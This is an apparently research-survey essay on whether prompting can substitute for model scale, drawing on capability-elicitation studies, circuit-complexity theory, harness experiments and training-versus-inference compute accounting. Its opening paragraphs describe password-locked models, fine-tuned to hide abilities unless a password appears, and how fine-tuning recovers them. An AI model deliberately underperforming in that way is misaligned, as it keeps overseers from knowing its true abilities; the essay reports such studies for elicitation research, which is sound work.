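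Researchers normally don't know a model's ceiling, so they can't tell how close a prompt has come to it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover full performance without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. It could also unlock other abilities, including some hidden behind different passwords. A few demonstrations of one skill can hardly teach a different one, so the models must already have had those abilities.

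Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, however, and prompts worked less well. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) hid abilities in a way that was harder to undo. Prompts recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. Even the best prompt anyone finds can therefore leave a model well short of the abilities it gained in training. These experiments don't show how large the shortfall usually is, because deliberately hidden abilities may be harder to reach than those of an ordinary model.

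### Prompts that contain little information

If prompts mostly bring out what a model can already do, they should work even when they say very little about how to do the task. The best-known example is the sentence "Let's think step by step." Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that it raised the score of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, from 10.4% to 40.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must have learned the steps in training. Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, which may account for much of the gain.

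Min and colleagues tested this more directly in 2022 by putting wrong answers in few-shot prompts. An ordinary prompt for judging film reviews contains several reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". They assigned the labels at random. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, this usually lowered accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the right kind of text, the possible labels and the format. The models seemed to use the examples to identify a task they already knew how to do.

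Later experiments complicated this finding. Yoo and colleagues found in 2022 that correct labels mattered much more on some tasks than the average suggested. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that every good review was marked negative and every bad one positive. Small models mostly answered as before, while the largest followed the reversed labels and scored well below chance. Unlike random labels, which leave a model with only its earlier training to rely on, reversed labels follow a rule, and the large models learned it from the examples. This is evidence against the view that examples only identify a task, and it fits Branwen's claim that larger networks are better at learning from the text they are given.

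In 2023, Lin and colleagues studied how much post-training adds to a base model by comparing base and post-trained models token by token on the same text. For one version of Llama 2, the post-trained model chose the base model's top-ranked token about 78% of the time, and the differences were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and safety warnings. They then gave base models a fixed prompt with instructions and three sample exchanges. With this prompt, some base models did as well as their post-trained versions on the team's test of about 1,000 requests.

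In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that the method still lagged behind post-training on established tests of instruction-following, especially with stronger base models, and that adding examples did not close the gap. The post-training that Lin and colleagues studied also dates from 2023, and developers have since added far more training in reasoning. Three sample exchanges are unlikely to make up for that.

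Some of the best evidence for a ceiling comes from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which a model did fairly well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the web, and much worse with others. The rule is the same for every shift and takes one sentence to explain, so the number should have made little difference if the model had been working from the explanation. These experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and models trained to reason at length may do better.

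### Larger models write better prompts

Scale can also help with writing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to generate possible instructions from a few example inputs and outputs, tests each one, and keeps the one that scores best. With InstructGPT, the chosen instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 language tasks tested.

"Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" tested eight OpenAI models by having each write 250 instructions. Larger models wrote better ones on average, as did models trained to follow instructions. Finding a good prompt cost less overall with the larger models, even though each token cost more.

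But the program needs only one good instruction, and small models produced some good ones when given enough attempts. More searching can partly replace a larger model to write the prompts, but with diminishing returns. With InstructGPT as the writer, the best of 64 suggestions was about as good as a human's, and further rounds of revising the best suggestions usually didn't produce a better one. Searching for a better way to ask for step-by-step work raised the GSM8K score only from 40.7% to 43.0%. This levelling off could reflect a ceiling, or it could mean that the search kept trying similar sentences.

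### Old prompts on a new model

When developers release a better model, users usually change their prompts too, so it is hard to tell which change improved the results. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026), Jahani, Manning and colleagues separated the two effects using two experiments with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. The experiments used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which generate images from written descriptions.

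In the first experiment, each participant tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures. In the second, each designed a logo from a short brief. One brief asked for a family-owned brewery's logo that included a pine tree, hops and barley; the brewery was in Vermont. Jahani and colleagues assigned people to a model at random and didn't tell them which one they had. Everyone had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work on its own.

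A program scored the copies by their similarity to the original, averaged over ten images per prompt. For the logos, a language model judged nearly 21 million pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into a quality score for each logo. They had tried human judges, who often disagreed with one another.

People using the newer model got better results in both tasks, and their prompts were about a quarter longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

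| Change | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| New model and new prompts (total gain) | 0.0164 | 0.808 |
| New model, old prompts | 0.0084 (51% of the total) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Switching to new prompts on the new model | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Switching to new prompts on the old model | 0.0020 | −0.013 |

In the copying task, people would have lost about half of the improvement if they had kept writing prompts as they did for the old model. In the logo task, nearly all of the improvement came from the model, and the 7% from prompts could be due to chance. These percentages exaggerate how much the effect of prompts differed between the tasks. In standard deviations of each task's scores, new prompts added about 0.09 to the copies and 0.04 to the logos. The model alone added about 0.10 to the copies and 0.53 to the logos, so the prompts' share of the logo gain was small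 mainly because the new model was so much better at logos.

The last row of the table bears most directly on whether prompts can replace scale. If prompts could substitute for a better model, the longer prompts should have helped DALL-E 2 as well, but Jahani and colleagues found no clear benefit in either task. A detailed description helps only if the model can draw the details. They conclude that prompts complement better models, so each helps more when combined with the other.

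The evidence that prompts and models are complements is weaker than it looks. In the copying task, the new prompts added 0.0079 on the new model and 0.0020 on the old one, and only the first gain is clearly different from zero. Complementarity depends on the difference between the two gains, which is 0.0059. Judging from the published p-values, that difference has a standard error of about 0.005 if the two estimates are independent. They come from the same prompts, so the true standard error may be smaller, but the difference could still be due to chance.

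A better model also made up for some weak prompts: with the prompts held fixed, the upgrade helped most among the lowest-scoring images. Longer prompts weren't always better. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, usually to add detail. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the new model's advantage, probably because the added details weren't in the original picture. In the logo task, it made no clear difference.

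These findings may not apply to language models. A prompt for an image generator describes the result, while a prompt for a language model can also include solved examples or a procedure, and the model can write out intermediate steps and use them. A weak language model might therefore gain from a longer prompt in ways that DALL-E 2 could not. The study also covers only one upgrade, between models that may differ in much more than scale. Some evidence from language models is similar, since the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models gained more from examples and chains of thought than small ones did. In the queens puzzle, however, smaller models gained more percentage points from the structured prompt.

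### Can anyone tell bringing out from adding?

Holtzman and Tan raise a more basic objection, arguing that we can evaluate a language model only in combination with a prompt and a method for choosing tokens. Without these, the model only assigns probabilities to text and can't answer a question. They compare this to measuring how fast a program runs, which makes sense only on particular hardware. If they are right, there may be no fact about what a model can do apart from its prompt.

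If the ceiling is defined as the best score any prompt can produce, the claim that prompts can't raise it is true by definition, because any score a prompt achieves was already possible. No experiment could disprove the claim, and no one could use it to decide whether to write a better prompt or pay for a bigger model.

The claim that prompts only bring out what a model learned in training can be tested if it is about where the necessary information comes from. Suppose a researcher invents a code after a model's training has ended, with a random symbol for each letter. One prompt gives the correct table of symbols, and another gives a wrong table of the same length and format. If the model decodes messages only with the correct table, the prompt supplied information that training had not. But when a prompt's examples work almost as well with random labels as with correct ones, the knowledge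 must have come from training.

Password-locked models offer another way to test whether a prompt brings out a skill the model already has. A researcher could take two similar models, teach a skill to only one, and then train that one to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. If a prompt without the password produces the skill in the locked model but not in the other, it is bringing out something learned earlier. If it works equally well in both, the prompt is probably supplying what the task needs.

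Even then, someone who believes scale sets the ceiling could reasonably reply that the model already had the general skill of looking things up in a table, and that the prompt merely gave it a table to use. The question is then how many tasks such general skills can cover, which depends partly on theorems about what a fixed network can compute from its prompt. But the reply also implies that a small model with enough general skill could take on a new task without more training, which is a large concession. And a prompt that only elicits an existing skill can still save money. The commas taught GPT-3 nothing about addition, but they improved its arithmetic, so anyone planning to train a larger model for that purpose would have done well to try them first.

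## Whether a prompt can add an ability the model lacks

Suppose someone asks a language model whether one-way bus routes connect two stops in an unfamiliar town. To answer, the model needs knowledge of the bus map, the skill of searching for a route, and enough steps of computation to follow the route to its end. A prompt can help with each of these, but in different ways and with different limits.

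### Knowledge

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these facts at random, so the models couldn't predict them without memorizing them, and the amount of information was easy to calculate. Storing one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits, and storing a whole biography without the name takes about 48 bits.

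A model that saw each fact 1,000 times in training could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters hold roughly 4 million biographies. A 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead used sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the amount it memorised stopped growing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and a different family of transformers, and got a much lower figure.

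| What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Biographies, with parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
| Random labels, another family of transformers | 0.8 |

Models store facts less efficiently from real training text than from the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without the junk, even with 100 exposures to each fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixtures of experts stored nearly as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters, so such a model can store many facts while using few parameters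 on each token.

A prompt holds far less. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 15.6 bits, so 14 billion bits would fill at least about 900 million tokens. But most questions need only a few facts, and a sentence can supply one that training left out. That fact has to come from the user, a program that searches documents, or an optimiser with access to the answers. An instruction to think carefully may help a model recall a fact it has already stored, or work one out from others it knows, but it can't supply one that is missing.

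Small models lack many obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data. This may not matter to someone who uses a small model with a good search program, provided the program finds the right document.

### Skills learned from long prompts

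In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn to translate a language from their prompts. They chose Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any text on the web. The models received material from a grammar book, a word list and a collection of translated sentences. The researchers scored translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. The models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

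In 2024, Aycock and colleagues separated the Kalamang grammar book's explanations from its translated examples, and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. A fine-tuned ordinary translation model did about as well as the language model with the book. The prompt did give the language model something new, since it could not have known the Kalamang words otherwise. But there was no good evidence that it could use the grammatical explanations. Models that reason at length may be better at this.

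Research on many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of solved examples in the prompt, had a similar history. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro override biases from its training and learn numerical rules, with results comparable to fine-tuning. The same year, Bertsch and colleagues studied long prompts for classification and concluded that most of the gain came from the model looking back at examples similar to the new question. A model that does this may answer correctly without having learned the task as a whole, and it will struggle with a question unlike any of the examples.

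*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why prompts work well for some tasks and badly for others. In this account, a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a probability for each task, and the prompt shifts those probabilities, which lets the model adapt quickly to any task its training covered. But Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so no prompt can bring back a task that training ruled out. The paper concludes that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the model's parameters.

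### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer is a series of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once using the results of the layer before. The number of layers is fixed, so the model performs the same number of sequential steps before producing each token, however hard the question is.

Computer scientists analyse this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute with 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski,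 2026) recounts earlier researchers' proof that such circuits can imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. They can do so because each layer mostly multiplies, adds and averages numbers, which shallow threshold circuits can also do.

Counting votes fits easily within this limit. Following a long bus route may not, because a model that looks up one stop at a time has to find each stop before it can look up the next. A deeper network can use some layers to join direct connections into two-stop routes, and later layers to join those into four-stop routes, then eight. The depth needed then grows only with the logarithm of the route's length. Larger models usually have more layers, so scale can help here, but for any given model, some maps will still be too large.

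A prompt doesn't add layers to a model, so if the model has to answer immediately, even a perfect explanation of route-finding only gives the same shallow circuit more input.

### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

Every token a model writes becomes input to its next pass through all its layers. On the bus map, the model can write down the stop it has reached, read it back and look up the next one. If it writes 200 tokens, it makes 200 passes, and each can build on the last.

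A very short chain of thought is not enough. If a model writes ten tokens and has two choices for each, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit could check them all in parallel. Gai and colleagues use this argument to prove that a model remains within TC⁰ if the length of its chain grows only logarithmically with the input's length, because the number of possible chains then grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

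They also tested how the number of written steps affects accuracy on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, in which every result is a remainder after division by 11. They trained three-layer transformers to write out a set number of steps before answering. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps. With 19 or 20 steps, the model did as well alone as with a harness that let it propose 16 versions of each step and kept a correct one. The harness had access to the correct steps, so it gave the model a lot of help.

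A prompt that makes a model reason at length can therefore let it solve problems that it couldn't solve in one pass, without giving it any new facts. This fits the third view, since the benefit comes from extra computation at run time. The first view is also partly right, because a small model that writes enough steps can solve some problems that a larger one can't solve in one pass.

### A transformer that can run any program

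Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that, with the right prompts, one transformer can compute everything that a computer can. In their theorem, Γ is a transformer of fixed size. For every computable function φ, there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

Γ reads π followed by x, writes a finite chain of thought, and outputs φ(x)

The same model Γ is used for every function, so it can't have memorised them all, because there are infinitely many. Each function's prompt π is the same for every input, so it can't list all the answers, because there can be infinitely many inputs.

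The prompt is a program for a simple machine that Qiu and colleagues designed, which stores 0s and 1s on two endless tapes. The machine has instructions for moving along a tape, writing a digit, jumping to another instruction depending on the current digit, and stopping, which are enough to express any program. The prompt spells out these instructions in an alphabet of 23 tokens, and the transformer records each action as it carries them out. From this record, the transformer can work out what is on the tapes, as one could reconstruct a chess position from a list of moves. A computation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps needs a chain of thought of at most t·log t tokens, up to a constant factor.

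This is the strongest theoretical support for the first view, since it means that a fixed number of parameters need not limit which functions a model can compute. But it doesn't show that anyone can prompt a trained model this way. Qiu and colleagues chose Γ's parameters by hand to make it run their machine, and the proof doesn't imply that training a model to predict web text would produce anything similar. They also assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention, in which each token attends only to the earlier tokens that match best, whereas ordinary transformers spread attention over all earlier tokens.

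Γ also never makes a mistake. A trained model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly. Even a perfect model would need a prompt containing the whole program and every fact it requires, and someone who could write all of that for a task such as translating Kalamang would have little need for a language model to do it.

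### What a prompt cannot change in a trained model

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked what prompts can do when the model's parameters are fixed. They studied prefix-tuning, which places optimised lists of numbers in front of the text at every layer. Every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so if no prefix can do something, no text prompt placed in front of the input can either.

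Their argument concerns attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. At each position, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens read so far and averages their contents by those weights. If a prefix takes a share p of the weight, the rest shrinks in proportion:

new weight = old weight × (1 − p)

Suppose a token gives one word 60% of its attention and another 30%. A prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these to 30% and 15%, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning can change which words get the most attention. The prefix also adds its own contents to the average, but a prefix of length one can only push the result in a single direction, which doesn't depend on the text.

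Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort digits in ascending order. After fine-tuning, it could sort them in descending order. With an optimised prefix instead, it couldn't, because the prefix left its attention on the smallest digits. Given ten digits that included only one 3, the model with the prefix produced a sequence with five 3s.

The formula is exact only where the prefix hasn't already changed the numbers that represent the text, as in the first layer. In later layers, a prefix can affect attention indirectly. The abstract of *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* calls prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the version on Oxford's repository, but "potentially less expressive" in the conference version.

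Petrov's and Qiu's results are compatible because Qiu and colleagues chose parameters that would make their prompts work, while Petrov and colleagues asked what a prompt can do with parameters somebody else has chosen. Petrov's team also found that a prefix can get a model to solve some new tasks by combining skills it already has. If the sorting model had also learned to reverse a list, a prompt might have got it to sort in descending order by sorting the list and then reversing it. How much a prompt can add therefore depends partly on how reliably the model can combine its skills.

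Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer, whatever its parameters, can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt can grow only at a limited rate with the length of the answers. This is because a prompt carries a limited amount of information. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, for example, carries at most about 15,600 bits, so it can't determine the answers to 20,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A short program can still answer an unlimited number of questions that follow a rule, which is why Yu and colleagues see no conflict with Qiu's theorem.

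They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other search problems, none of which has a known one. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though this was still unproved in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). A suitable prompt may therefore exist with no practical way to find it, although optimisers often find good ones.

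### What a harness can add

Gai and colleagues used the bus-map problem in its general form to show what a harness can add. They took a network of N points joined by one-way links and asked whether any route leads from one given point to another. The model only has to answer questions such as "Is there a link from A to B?", which requires nothing more than looking up an entry in a table. The harness does the rest:

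1. It starts with a list containing only the first point.
2. It asks the model which unvisited points have a direct link from the points on the list.
3. It marks those points as visited and makes them the new list.
4. It repeats this until there are no new points, then checks whether it has visited the destination.

This takes at most N² calls to the model and an amount of memory proportional to N. Gai and colleagues also asked whether a single model could solve the problem from the full map, with at most a very short chain of thought. Such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess its next step. Simple circuits can turn any NL problem into a route-finding problem. If such a model could always find routes, every NL problem would therefore be in TC⁰, which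 complexity theorists believe is impossible.

That belief is a conjecture, and three results about computation from 2026 neither prove nor refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI disproved a widely used assumption about the time needed to solve logic problems, but Gai and colleagues need a different assumption. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) covers an October result showing that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory, whereas the conjecture about NL concerns guessing. In November, Anthropic's AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an important result about the difficulty of algebraic calculations, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as these.

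The theorem has limited bearing on language models. The harness's own code does the searching, and the model only looks up links, which an ordinary program could also do. The theorem also excludes long chains of thought, in which a model could carry out the search itself. On a map with 1,000 points, the table of links has a million entries, and a chain that grows with the logarithm of that number might be only a few dozen tokens long, while current models often write thousands.

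### Training the harness's work into the model

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do without its harness. They used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The largest version of the harness called the model 85 times per problem. The model first made 64 independent attempts, then read them in groups of four and wrote a new solution for each group. It repeated this step on the 16 new solutions to get 4, and then on those 4 to get a single solution.

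The model scored about 31% with a single attempt and 43.6% with the 85 calls. The researchers then wrote out successful runs as long transcripts and trained the same model to produce the whole transcript, including the answer, in one go. Its score levelled off near 36%, so it kept about two fifths of the harness's gain. Adjusting more of its parameters during training added at most 2.2 percentage points in the tests they highlight. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the transcripts instead, that model scored higher than the first model had with the harness.

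This suggests that the harness did something the smaller model couldn't learn to do alone, and that scale could replace the harness. But the 4-billion-parameter model had both more parameters and the extra training, and the paper's text gives no score for it without that training. It may already have been much better at mathematics before the training. Gai and colleagues also say they used a smaller harness, with only four calls, when testing training settings. The larger model may therefore have beaten that harness, not the one that scored 43.6%.

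Smaller experiments showed a similar pattern. Gai and colleagues trained models with 680,000 parameters on a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a maze. One search harness solved 99% of familiar puzzles, while models of the same size trained on its searches did far worse. The gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the trained models grew. The largest trained models outperformed a different harness, which backtracked after unpromising moves.

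The theorem can't explain why the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded, because it applies to every model with a fixed number of layers, including that one. The harness may have helped simply because its 64 independent attempts gave it many chances to find a good idea, and its later calls could discard mistakes. The researchers had also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. In their arithmetic experiment, longer reasoning let a model match its harness without becoming any larger, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model might have come closer to 43.6% with thinking mode on.

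## What remains of the gain when compute is held fixed

People who hold the third view think prompts help mainly because they make a model read or write more text. If they are right, a prompt that seems to replace a larger model replaces training compute with run-time compute, and the gain should shrink once the larger model, or a simpler way of using the small one, gets the same compute.

### Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

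In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far developers can trade between training compute and inference compute, for example by training a smaller model for longer or by having a model attempt a problem many times. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, their rule of thumb was that each technique could reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten. Reducing training compute that much would require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. They gave no range for chain of thought, the only prompting method they studied, because people either use it or don't.

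MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, later compared this estimate with results on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. One model needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and a second model, trained with a tenth of the compute, needed 1.6 million. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Each of the second model's tokens probably takes less compute to generate. If both models split their training compute optimally between size and data, the second has about a third of the parameters, and its total run-time compute is only about 4.5 times the first model's.

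Others interpret the same estimate differently. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 10 times the run-time compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that performance depends on the product of the two, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. Extra run-time compute would then have the same diminishing returns as extra training compute.

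Inference compute can replace training compute at a much better rate when a program can check the answers. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for a problem and filters them with example tests. A 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidates outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much training compute. By the 2N rule, the smaller one used about 33 times as much compute per problem, because it wrote a thousand times as many candidates but each took about one-thirtieth of the compute.

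### What examples and reasoning cost

Among the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, those with higher compute-equivalent gains tended to use more compute, either in further training or at run time. This is what one would expect if much of the gain comes from the extra compute.

One reported gain would look quite different if compute per query were held fixed. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model trained to judge solutions picked the best. This method outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken 26 times as much compute to train. But writing and judging 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute as writing one. Since the large model uses about 29 times as much compute per token, the small one needed about seven times as much compute per problem to beat it.

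Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain of thought increases the compute for a query tenfold, but they compared only the length of the reasoning with the length of the bare answer and left out the text the model reads. If a model reads 200 tokens and its output grows from 20 tokens to 200, the total grows from 220 to 400, so by the 2N rule the query takes 1.8 times as much compute. The waiting time may still grow nearly tenfold, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

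Few-shot examples, by contrast, require an estimated five to fifty times as much compute because they add text for the model to read. That text is often the same on every query, so a server can avoid most of the added compute by caching the model's internal results for the fixed part of the prompt, that is, storing them and reusing them for later questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can answer its customers' questions with either of two models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. One has 8 billion parameters and gets a long prompt with examples and a request for reasoning. The other has 70 billion parameters and gets a short, plain prompt.

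| | Small model, long prompt | Large model, short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 200 |
| Tokens written | 800 | 20 |
| Compute per query | 4.48 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3.08 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| Compute per query with 1,800 prompt tokens cached | 1.60 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3.08 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These models did not use the same training compute. The small model's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would train the 70-billion-parameter model on only 1.7 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for the small model, 1.97 for the large model trained with that compute, and 1.93 for the large model in the table. At equal training compute, the prompt therefore has to make up for a loss gap of about 0.05 instead of 0.09. This comparison does not count the compute used to process the prompt.

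The result is different when the models are compared on compute per query. Without caching, the small model uses 1.45 times as much compute as the large one. The company would have to cut 875 tokens of examples or reasoning, leaving 1,925 tokens in total, to stay within the large model's compute budget. With caching, the small model uses about half as much compute as the large one, so the company could add 925 tokens within the same budget.

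For total compute, the company has to count queries. The small model saves 5.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and, without caching, loses 1.40 × 10¹³ on each query. It stays cheaper until

5.58 × 10²⁴ / 1.40 × 10¹³ ≈ 400 billion queries

A service with a billion queries a day would reach the break-even point in about 13 months. With caching, the small model uses less total compute at any volume. If someone else has already trained both models and offers them for free, the company can ignore the training compute, and without caching the large model uses less compute from the first query. Run-time compute is a large share of the total in practice. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that running models accounted for 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021.

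Searching for the prompt also takes compute, but only once. If an optimiser runs the small model 10,000 times at the full prompt length, it uses 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of the model's training compute. This is negligible when spread over billions of queries, but for someone with only 1,000 questions it adds ten runs per question, plus the compute used by the model that proposes the prompts. The amount of search needed also depends on the optimiser. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks with between a half and a seventh as many test runs.

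The example leaves out the compute for attention between tokens, which would add about 2% for a typical 8-billion-parameter model at this length, by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula. It also leaves out the memory that cached text takes up and the compute for attention between new tokens and that text. The training figures omit reinforcement learning. Most importantly, the example doesn't show that the two models answer equally well.

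The comparison also depends heavily on the large model answering in 20 tokens. If the large model reasoned unprompted, as many current models do, and also wrote 800 tokens, it would need about three times as much compute per query as the small one without caching. The small model would then use less compute by every measure, but it would lose the advantage of extra reasoning.

### Small models with more attempts

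The accounting shows how much compute each option uses, but only experiments can show how well the models do with equal compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2, given extra run-time compute, with a model about 14 times as large that answered each problem once. Both were tested on 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

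The smaller model used its extra compute either to write a solution and revise it several times, or to search among possible solutions while a second model scored each step. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best way to use the compute at each level. This did as well as picking the best of many independent solutions, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

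To match the two models' total compute, they set the cost of training and running the small model equal to that of a model M times as large:

6ND + 2N·k·T = M·(6ND + 2NT)

D is the number of training tokens, T is the number of tokens the large model writes over its lifetime, and k is how many times as many the small model can write. Solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)·D/T

The small model's allowance therefore depends on how heavily people use it. For M = 14, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues tested give:

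| Tokens written by the large model, per training token | Extra tokens for the small model, k |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When the models are used lightly, the compute saved by training the small model can cover hundreds of attempts at each problem. With those extra attempts, the small model often beat the larger one on easy and medium problems. The larger model usually did better under heavy use or on hard problems, and extra run-time compute hardly helped on the hardest ones. Snell and colleagues conclude that training compute and run-time compute are not interchangeable one for one.

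Snell and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours the small model because it leaves out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. It also provides little evidence about prompts. They found that prompts alone did not get the model to revise its answers effectively, so they trained it to do so. They expected later models to learn this skill in ordinary training.

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared models of several sizes at equal compute per problem. In one experiment, each model answered school mathematics problems many times, and the researchers chose the answer by a vote that gave better-rated solutions more weight. When compute was low, many attempts by a small model beat a few attempts by a larger one. As compute increased, the small model's accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook it. Their fit implies that the best model size grows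 as C^0.84, where C is the compute per problem. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be about seven times as large and generate about 1.4 times as many tokens.

Accuracy from voting provably levels off as the number of attempts grows. With enough attempts, the vote always picks the model's most likely final answer, so accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. More votes can't correct the answer to a problem on which the model usually makes the same mistake.

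Wu and colleagues also tested a search method that builds solutions step by step and gives more attempts to promising beginnings. They compared it with voting on MATH problems, using two sizes of Llemma, a family of models trained for mathematics:

| Model and method | Solutions per problem | Compute per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, voting | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 45.5% |
| 7 billion, search | 32 | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 46.8% |
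| 34 billion, voting | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 46.7% |
| 34 billion, search | 32 | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 49.2% |

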